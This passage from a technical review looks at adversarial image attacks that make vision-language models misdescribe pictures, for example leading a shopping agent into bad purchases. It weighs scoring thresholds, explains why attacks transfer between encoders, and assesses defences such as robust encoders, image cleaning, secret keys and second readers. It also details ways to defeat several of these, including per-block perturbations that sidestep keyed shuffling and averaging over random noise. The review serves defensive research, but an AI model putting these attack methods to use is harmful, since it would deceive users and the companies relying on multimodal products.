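A success rate of 75 per cent depends on what the researchers count as a success. Jia and colleagues asked each model to describe both the altered image and the target picture in a sentence. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The researchers told GPT-4o to give scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and not to lower the score much for extra information that contradicts nothing. A description that mixes the original photograph with the target can therefore pass.

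Wang, Ma and colleagues, who used the same five surrogates, budget and scoring instructions, also report results at stricter thresholds.

| Model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
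| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% |
| **Commercial average** | **75.1%** | **57.0%** | **47.9%** | **30.5%** |
| **Average of six open models** | **87.7%** | **72.4%** | **64.1%** | **44.5%** |

The same images fooled the commercial models three times out of four at the lowest threshold, but less than a third of the time at 0.8. On GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 60.8 to 17.7 per cent. Strict scoring also makes the commercial models look better relative to the open ones. The attack's success rate on commercial models was 86 per cent of its rate on open models at a threshold of 0.5, but only 69 per cent at 0.8.

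The right threshold depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a shopping assistant to misidentify a handbag as another type of product needs the output to match the target only in its general subject, so 0.5 may be strict enough. An attacker who wants the model to report particular details, such as the number of people in a room, needs a much closer match. Published comparisons should therefore report results at several thresholds, as Wang, Ma and colleagues do.

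The choice of pictures can affect results as much as a change of threshold. Jia and colleagues used only 100 pairs of pictures for some of their experiments. Their attack averaged 85.5 per cent on these pairs against the first six commercial models, compared with 75.0 per cent on all 1,000. The averages for MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 were also about 10 points higher on the smaller set, so it was probably easier. Comparisons within that set are still useful, but its rates should not be compared with those from the full set.

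A different judge model could also change the figures. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had four models decide whether the same 100 captions matched their photographs. Pairs of judges agreed in 84 to 98 per cent of cases, and all the judges that gave a valid answer agreed in 82 cases. Differences of a few points between studies with different judges mean little. The judges made yes-or-no decisions, and they might agree less on a similarity score. The test compared the judges only with one another, not with people.

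MPCAttack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 38.3 per cent of attempts in tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, and in 39.0 per cent in tests by Jia and colleagues. This agreement gives some reassurance about the result, but the two groups are not independent because Xiaojun Jia belongs to both.

### Visible traces and missing controls

A budget of 16/255 is twice the typical 8/255, and some of the changes may be visible. Jia and colleagues report distortion in three example pictures that corresponds to a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255 in each colour value. The pictures' structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.77, where 1 means identical. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' images, made from different photographs with an average limit of 8/255, scored 0.92.

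Visible changes to the image could help explain why the attack works, as well as alert a person to it. If the altered image contains a faint outline of the target, a model that mentions the target is describing something that is really there. Researchers could check for this by asking people what they see in the altered images. They could also blend in as much of the target picture as the limit on pixel changes allows, without using any encoder. If this plain blend fooled the model nearly as often as the computed image, the attack would owe little to weaknesses that the encoders share. Jia and colleagues did not test such a blend.

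Two weak attacks in the paper's comparison, COA and AnyAttack, partly fill the gap. They used the same target pictures and had the same budget, but neither succeeded in more than 0.9 per cent of attempts on any of the first six commercial models. The scoring therefore rarely counts a success by accident, and using the full budget is not enough to make an attack succeed. But these attacks may have left fewer visible traces of the target than a plain blend would, so they do not settle the question.

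In Qian and Kang's tests, simply adding the words "Best Deal" to product pictures made GPT-4o choose the expensive item 19 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for their computed attack with one surrogate. A visible label is easier to notice, but a company worried about dishonest merchants should include it in its tests.

Results on unaltered images are just as necessary. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested questions about text in pictures, LLaVA answered 51.2 per cent wrongly before the attack and 64.2 per cent after it. The 13-point increase measures the attack's effect better than the final figure does. In a separate test, they found that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 chest X-rays under attack, but they do not report how many it misdiagnosed without the attack.

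### Why separately trained encoders share weaknesses

An image computed to mislead CLIP can also mislead encoders that other companies trained from scratch. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) computed an attack on three versions of CLIP. It outperformed earlier attacks on five of six open models, including some with SigLIP or AIMv2 encoders. They think the attack transfers because different models concentrate on the same meaningful parts of a picture, a tendency they call a shared visual focus, but the attack's success is only indirect evidence for this explanation.

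More direct measurements give this explanation limited support. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ranked the patches of each picture by how much attention they received from a model, and compared the top fifth for different models. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of patches in both selections by the number in at least one. Two random selections would share 4 per cent of all patches and together cover 36 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.11. CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA scored 0.112, no better than chance, even though LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP. SigLIP scored 0.156 with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.095 with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16.

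The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when they instead used CLIP to find the patches most relevant to a caption of the picture. The regions that matter for describing a picture may therefore overlap somewhat between models, even though their attention in general does not. This is why the attack puts most of its budget into those regions. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so the low scores do not rule out some other shared focus.

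Learning from captions may be a more important common factor. SigLIP and the smaller CLIP were almost equally good surrogates for LLaVA, although different companies trained them with different objectives. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, was much worse. An encoder trained to match images with captions has to respond to whatever patterns suggest a dog or a lamp, including faint ones that people overlook. Two encoders that learned from similar captions may well pick up some of the same faint patterns. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison had only one target and the surrogates differed in more than their training.

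Different encoders seem to have more in common in their middle layers than in their final ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues' attack matches the target in selected intermediate layers as well as in the last layer. Without the intermediate-layer matching, success fell from 69 to 36 per cent on GPT-5.4, but only from 94 to 90 per cent on LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA-1.6 uses a CLIP encoder, like three of the five surrogates, so matching the last layer was almost enough. On GPT-5.4, whose encoder is undisclosed, matching the intermediate layers accounted for nearly half of the successes. The test used 100 pairs of pictures, but a drop as large as the one on GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

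Yuan and colleagues also distinguish between broad and fine patterns in the pixels. They argue that the gradient from a surrogate contains smooth, large-scale changes that affect many encoders, and fine-grained changes that affect mainly the surrogate. Their attack therefore multiplies each component of the gradient by

(1 − d)ᵖ

where d runs from 0 for the smoothest pattern to 1 for the finest, and p sets how strongly the filter acts. The filter uses no information about any particular encoder.

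If these explanations are right, a company that trains a standard transformer on captions from the web may end up with a unique encoder that still makes many of the same mistakes as CLIP. Researchers could test this by measuring the similarity of many pairs of encoders, for instance with centred kernel alignment, and checking whether attacks transfer better between the more similar ones. A company could use the results to estimate how unusual its encoder has to be before hiding it offers much protection.

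## Choosing protections that work when the encoder is known

A company does not need to know how unusual its encoder is if its protections still work once an attacker has a copy of it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the only secret such a protection may depend on is a key that passes the tests of knowledge, replacement and independence. The company also needs to know how much the protection helps against an adaptive attack and how much it reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

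### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

One approach is to train the encoder so that small changes to the pixels no longer move its embeddings far. FARE, a method from 2024, starts from a public CLIP encoder f₀ and trains a new version f to minimise the average, over many images x, of

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the budget ε. For each image, the computer first searches for the perturbation that pushes the embedding furthest from the original one, then adjusts the weights to bring it back. This requires no captions or labels. Because δ = 0 is also within the budget, the embeddings of unaltered images stay close to CLIP's as well, so a builder can put the new encoder into an existing product without retraining the projector or language model.

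If training brings the largest distance for an image down to r, then f(x + δ) and f(x) are both within r of f₀(x), and so within 2r of each other. This bound may not hold for images outside the training set. According to Mei and colleagues, FARE's training measures the distance on the class token. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens instead, so any protection it gets is a side effect of training on the class token.

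In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with several robust encoders. The most useful was AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the usual CLIP encoder. Its developers trained it on altered images from the start, using image-text pairs from the web, and did not require its embeddings to stay near CLIP's. The attacker had all the weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives results for the strongest untargeted attack, with caption scores averaged over two datasets and question-answering accuracy averaged over four.

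| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with later parts also trained on altered images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

On unaltered images, AdvXLCLIP-L lowered caption scores by 4.2 points and accuracy on questions by 2.6 percentage points, but it preserved far more performance under attack than FARE did. FARE reduced performance on unaltered images most for reading text in pictures, where accuracy fell from 42.9 to 31.0 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent for AdvXLCLIP-L. The protection does not depend on secrecy, because the robust encoders are public and the attacker could compute gradients through the whole model. It is only partial, however, because the best-protected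 model still lost more than half of its caption score under attack.

A builder cannot get the same result by leaving CLIP in place and training only the later parts on altered images. When Malik and colleagues tried this, the caption score on unaltered images fell to 54.8 and the score under attack was zero. Further training AdvXLCLIP-L together with the rest of the model lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. A builder who adopts a robust encoder should therefore probably freeze it, even though this leaves the attacker with an exact copy.

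Robust encoders also helped against targeted attacks. In a small test with 25 pictures, each with three target captions, attacks on the CLIP version succeeded almost every time. FARE gave some protection at 4/255 but little at 8/255, while the two AdvXLCLIP-L models resisted most attacks at both.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Each training step includes an attack on the current model, and a three-step attack roughly quadruples the computation per training step. A builder who downloads a robust encoder avoids most of this computation but still has to train a projector and language model to fit it, unless the encoder stays close to CLIP, as FARE does.

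### Robust encoders as tools for attackers

Publishing a robust encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate. Mei and colleagues computed VEAttack images on ordinary CLIP and on two robust versions of it, FARE and TeCoA, and tested them on several models. The table gives caption scores on COCO. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two versions of LLaVA and 16/255 for the other models, which have different encoders.

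| Images computed on | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images computed on CLIP still worked best against LLaVA with CLIP, because the attacker had the exact encoder. Against the three models with other encoders, images computed on robust encoders did much more damage. Mei and colleagues explain that an attack on an ordinary encoder can rely on superficial patterns that don't affect other encoders, while an attack on a robust one must change what the picture appears to show.

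LLaVA with FARE scored 48.6 on attack images computed on FARE itself, but only 25.1 on those computed on TeCoA. A builder who tested the model only with attack images computed on its own encoder would therefore have overestimated its robustness, even with full access to the weights.

A developer deciding whether to publish a robust encoder has to weigh the benefit to builders against the risk to products that use other encoders. FARE, TeCoA and AdvXLCLIP are already public, so withholding another encoder of similar strength would do little to stop attackers. There is more reason for caution with an encoder that is much more robust than these. Before releasing it, the developer could measure how well attacks computed on it transfer to other encoders. These results concern untargeted attacks and may not apply to targeted ones, which make a model describe a picture the attacker has chosen. Companies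 with undisclosed encoders should add robust encoders to the surrogates they use in tests.

### Cleaning the image first

A company can also process each image before it reaches the encoder, to try to remove the perturbation without losing the picture. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences in October 2026 on the first group of six commercial models from their main comparison, with 100 pairs of pictures per model. The table gives the average success rates of their attack and an earlier one.

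| Cleaning step | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Reducing colour depth to 4 bits | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% |

JPEG compression discards some fine detail in an image, and total-variation minimisation smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels. ComDefend and DISCO use trained networks to rebuild the image. The median filter just replaces each pixel value with the middle value in its neighbourhood, but it worked almost as well as DISCO.

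Reducing the colour depth did little, probably because the attacker's changes were too large to be rounded away. With 4 bits, each colour channel has 16 possible values, spaced 17 levels apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker could change a value by up to 16 levels, and a value changed by that much usually rounds to the next permitted value instead of the original one.

Even DISCO reduced successful attacks by only about 31 per cent for IAU-FOA and 45 per cent for MPCAttack, and neither attack was adapted to it. Jia and colleagues describe no version of their attack designed for a particular cleaning step, so a builder should expect no better results than these. An attacker who knows that the company uses JPEG or a median filter can include the same step in every calculation. If the step has no usable gradient, the attacker can approximate one, as Athalye and colleagues did.

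The comparison covers only attack success, so a builder has to measure separately how much cleaning hurts performance on ordinary images. A median filter can remove thin lines, which may matter little for photographs of animals but a great deal for scanned forms. Cleaning takes little enough compute to use as an extra obstacle, but a builder has to test it against an adaptive attacker before claiming that it protects the product.

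### Transforming images with a secret key

The defences discussed so far have no key. Researchers have tried to add one since at least 2018, when *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* proposed a classifier with a secret transformation. The paper assumes the attacker knows the design and the training data, and can observe the classifier's answers, but does not have the key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) instead uses a key in a detector that looks for unusual values inside the network. The key determines which values and ranges the detector checks. If attackers learn to evade the detector, the owner changes the key.

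In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) developed three keyed transformations. The simplest divides the image into small blocks and shuffles the pixel values within each block, using the same secret order for every block. The developer trains the network on shuffled images, and the product shuffles each new image the same way.

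A block of n values has n! possible keys, according to *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020). A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, which can be ordered in about 1.2 × 10⁶¹ ways, equivalent to a 203-bit key. That is longer than a 128-bit AES key, so an attacker cannot try every key.

AprilPyone and Kiya used a different transformation, which encrypts the pixel values, and report 72.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report 71.4 per cent under attack at 8/255, when the attacker knew the algorithm and the network's weights but had to guess the key. An ordinary network scored 73.7 per cent without an attack.

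The owner can generate a new random key instantly, but then has to retrain the network to match it. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, reduced the training needed by fine-tuning a public network on shuffled images. Their best version scored 83.4 per cent on unaltered images, about 1.7 points below the unprotected network. They propose giving each device its own key, so that an attacker who extracts the model from one phone cannot use it to attack the others. In a vision-language model, each new key might also require adjusting the projector and language model.

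### What the key does not protect

The number of keys overstates the protection, because an attacker may not need the right one. Let v be the list of values in a block, and let P be the operation that shuffles it. If the attacker adds the same amount c to every value, then

P(v + c) = P(v) + c

whatever the key. Shuffling therefore leaves any perturbation that is uniform within each block unchanged. Such perturbations are coarse, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels still has 3,136 blocks that the attacker can brighten or darken separately. Yuan and colleagues' work on closed models suggests that smooth patterns transfer particularly well between encoders.

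A public starting point creates another weakness. The network that MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned begins, like CLIP, by multiplying the values in each patch by a matrix E. Suppose the secret blocks fit exactly inside the patches, and let P now shuffle all the blocks in a patch. If fine-tuning replaces E with E′ = EP⁻¹, where P⁻¹ undoes the shuffling, the first layer computes

E′P(v) = EP⁻¹P(v) = Ev

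where v is now the whole patch. With no other changes, the keyed network would then behave exactly like the public one, and every attack on the public network would work on it. MaungMaung and colleagues found that such attacks worked poorly on their networks, so their fine-tuning evidently did not lead to this solution. But the key does not rule it out, and a builder would have to check for it after every change of key.

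In that study's adaptive attack, the attacker fine-tunes the public network with a guessed key and attacks the result. The fully fine-tuned networks withstood it. But this attack did even worse than one computed directly on the public network, so it was not the strongest attack an informed opponent could make. The attacker could instead compute one image that works under many different keys. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which describes a detector with a fixed secret list of bits, considers this kind of attacker, who assigns probabilities to the secret's possible values and looks for an image that succeeds across them.

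AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker cannot see any output produced with the correct key. A public assistant would break this assumption, because it would apply the correct key to every picture a customer uploads. Attackers could then alter an image repeatedly and keep the changes that bring the assistant's answer closer to the one they want.

The keyed defences held up in these tests, but the same researchers designed both the defences and the adaptive attacks, and they tested classifiers instead of vision-language models. The key satisfies the replacement test only if retraining takes few resources, and it is still unsettled whether the key satisfies the knowledge test. A builder could reasonably experiment with a keyed transformation but should not yet rely on it as the main protection.

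### Fresh randomness for every image

Instead of keeping one key for months, a company can draw new random numbers for each image, for example by adding noise r to the pixels. These numbers are easy to replace and unrelated to anything public, but the attacker does not need to know them. Using Athalye and colleagues' averaging approach, the attacker can minimise

average over r of ℓ(f(x + δ + r))

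to find a perturbation δ that works for most draws. If the resulting image succeeds with 60 per cent of draws, an attacker who can upload it three times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent.

Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Against their strongest attack at 8/255, the noise raised scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, and it had little effect on unaltered images. The improvement remained substantial when the attacker averaged over noisy copies, but it did not hold against a fully adaptive attacker who knew everything about the defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

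Adding noise to an adversarial image increased the cosine similarity between its projected tokens and those of the original image from 0.53 to 0.71. This suggests that noise helped because the perturbation had moved the image to an unstable position, and the noise partly undid this. For the model with AdvXLCLIP-L and further adversarial training, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so noise made little difference.

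Defences can use stronger randomness. AprilPyone and Kiya mention one by Raff and colleagues that applies many random transformations to each image, but they note that it requires much more computation and lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

### Models without a separate encoder

A builder could also remove the encoder. According to Adept AI's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, Fuyu multiplies each image patch by a matrix and feeds the result into the first layer of its language model. Gemma 4's 12B version works in much the same way. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers each, converts each one with a single matrix multiplication, adds the patch's position and normalises the result. These steps use about 35 million weights in place of a 550-million-weight encoder.

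Google chose this design for speed and memory, as Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains, and makes no claim that it resists adversarial images.

If a company trained such a model privately, an attacker would have no exact encoder to download and would have to rely on surrogates or queries. Gemma 4 12B itself gives no such protection, because its weights are public and an attacker can compute gradients through the whole model.

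A language model with no separate encoder can still perform an encoder's function. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B the same 797 pictures with no caption, the right caption and wrong captions. They used centred kernel alignment to compare each layer's image tokens across these conditions. The similarity stayed close to 1 through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, then fell quickly. The early layers therefore process a picture almost the same way whatever text comes with it, as a separate encoder would.

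This suggests an attack that nobody in these studies tried. An attacker could alter an image so that its tokens at the twelfth layer are close to those of a chosen picture, without knowing the user's question. If a company fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B and kept the result private, the public early layers would give the attacker a starting point, just as a public encoder does. Harwath and colleagues studied how the model represents images and did not test its robustness, so we don't know whether this attack would work.

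Removing the encoder also exposes more image detail. Zhou used decoders to recover access codes from the visual tokens of Gemma 4 and Fuyu, which have no encoder, then repeated the test with 48 new codes. The decoders recovered 42 from Gemma 4 and 46 from Fuyu, but none from three models with encoders. An attacker cannot do this through the chat window and needs access to the internal tokens, for example through a server's cache, a log or a plug-in. Adding noise to the tokens or rounding them did not stop decoders retrained to overcome these defences. Merging neighbouring tokens prevented recovery but lost spatial detail. A company that removes the encoder should protect cached tokens as carefully as the original pictures.

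Leaving out the encoder may also lower accuracy. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measures how much useful information a picture gives the model, in nats (a unit like the bit). With about 260 image tokens, Gemma 4's 26B version, which has an encoder, scored 0.20 nats higher than the 12B version, which does not. The models also differ in size and training, so the encoder may not account for all the difference. Without robustness tests, security is not a good reason to choose a model without an encoder.

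### Safeguards after the encoder

If an attacker still makes the model misread a picture, the company can limit the consequences. The safeguards below can be public, and most of them work the same way whichever encoder the product uses.

Safety training on images can prevent harmful answers but not false descriptions that contain nothing harmful. A robust encoder can support this training. Malik and colleagues found that their robust models produced much less toxic text under image jailbreaks, even though the models had not been trained against jailbreaks and the attacker had all the weights.

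A company can also have a separate model check each answer before the user sees it. The altered pixels cannot directly affect a checker that receives only the text, but they may cause errors in one that also processes the picture through the same encoder. A text-only checker can detect dangerous instructions but not a plausible description that is wrong. To catch those, the company needs another source of information about the picture.

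A second independent reader could provide that information, but another commercial model may not be independent enough. Jia and colleagues' images succeeded 55.7 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and 75.6 per cent on Claude Opus 5, using the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. If p₁ and p₂ are two such success rates, the share of images that fool both models must satisfy

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

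Here, between 31.3 and 55.7 per cent of the 1,000 images led both models to describe the attacker's picture. Comparing the models' answers would probably have failed to flag most of these images.

A second reader with a robust encoder is a more promising choice. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, images computed on ordinary CLIP ruined LLaVA's captions but barely affected the version with FARE, so the two versions would often have disagreed. But an attacker who knows about the second reader can compute images on both encoders, so the builder has to test that attack too. The best check may be non-visual, such as confirming a price in the shop's database or identifying a product by its barcode.

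False alarms limit how widely a company can use a second reader. Suppose 100 of every million uploaded pictures are adversarial, and the two readers disagree about 2 per cent of ordinary pictures. For every million pictures, the company would get about 20,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. It could reserve the comparison for pictures that lead to a payment, a medical decision or another serious step.

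Limits on an agent's actions work even when every model that reads the image is wrong. For a shopping agent like the one Qian and Kang attacked, the company could use ordinary software to refuse purchases above a set price unless the user confirms them. An attacker who knows the rule can still cause a bad purchase below that price, but not an unlimited loss. The confirmation screen should show the picture next to the model's description of it, because people usually see an adversarial image correctly and can notice a mismatch. Users may stop reading these screens if they appear too often. Limits on actions also do not help someone who asks what is in a picture and trusts the answer.

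### Choosing protections for each case

A company that uses an unmodified public encoder without disclosing it should follow the first row of this table, because an attacker may identify the encoder. In all three cases, a product that takes actions based on images also needs limits on those actions, and a product that could give dangerous advice needs safety training on images.

| Encoder | What the attacker can obtain | Attacks to test | Main protection | What secrecy adds |
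|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and frozen | The exact encoder | Attacks on that encoder, on robust encoders and on the whole model | Switch to a robust encoder and train the later parts to fit it | Little against false captions, sometimes more for questions |
| Public, then privately fine-tuned | The starting weights | Attacks on the public version that anticipate fine-tuning, and attacks on the private version | Start from a robust encoder, or use adversarial fine-tuning such as Gen-AF once it passes adaptive tests | The measured difference between the two kinds of attack, until the weights leak |
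| Trained privately and undisclosed | Surrogates and the product's answers | Attacks on several surrogates, including robust ones, and attacks on the private encoder | Train on altered images from the start, and add a second reader for serious decisions | Some protection, which shrinks as transfer attacks improve |
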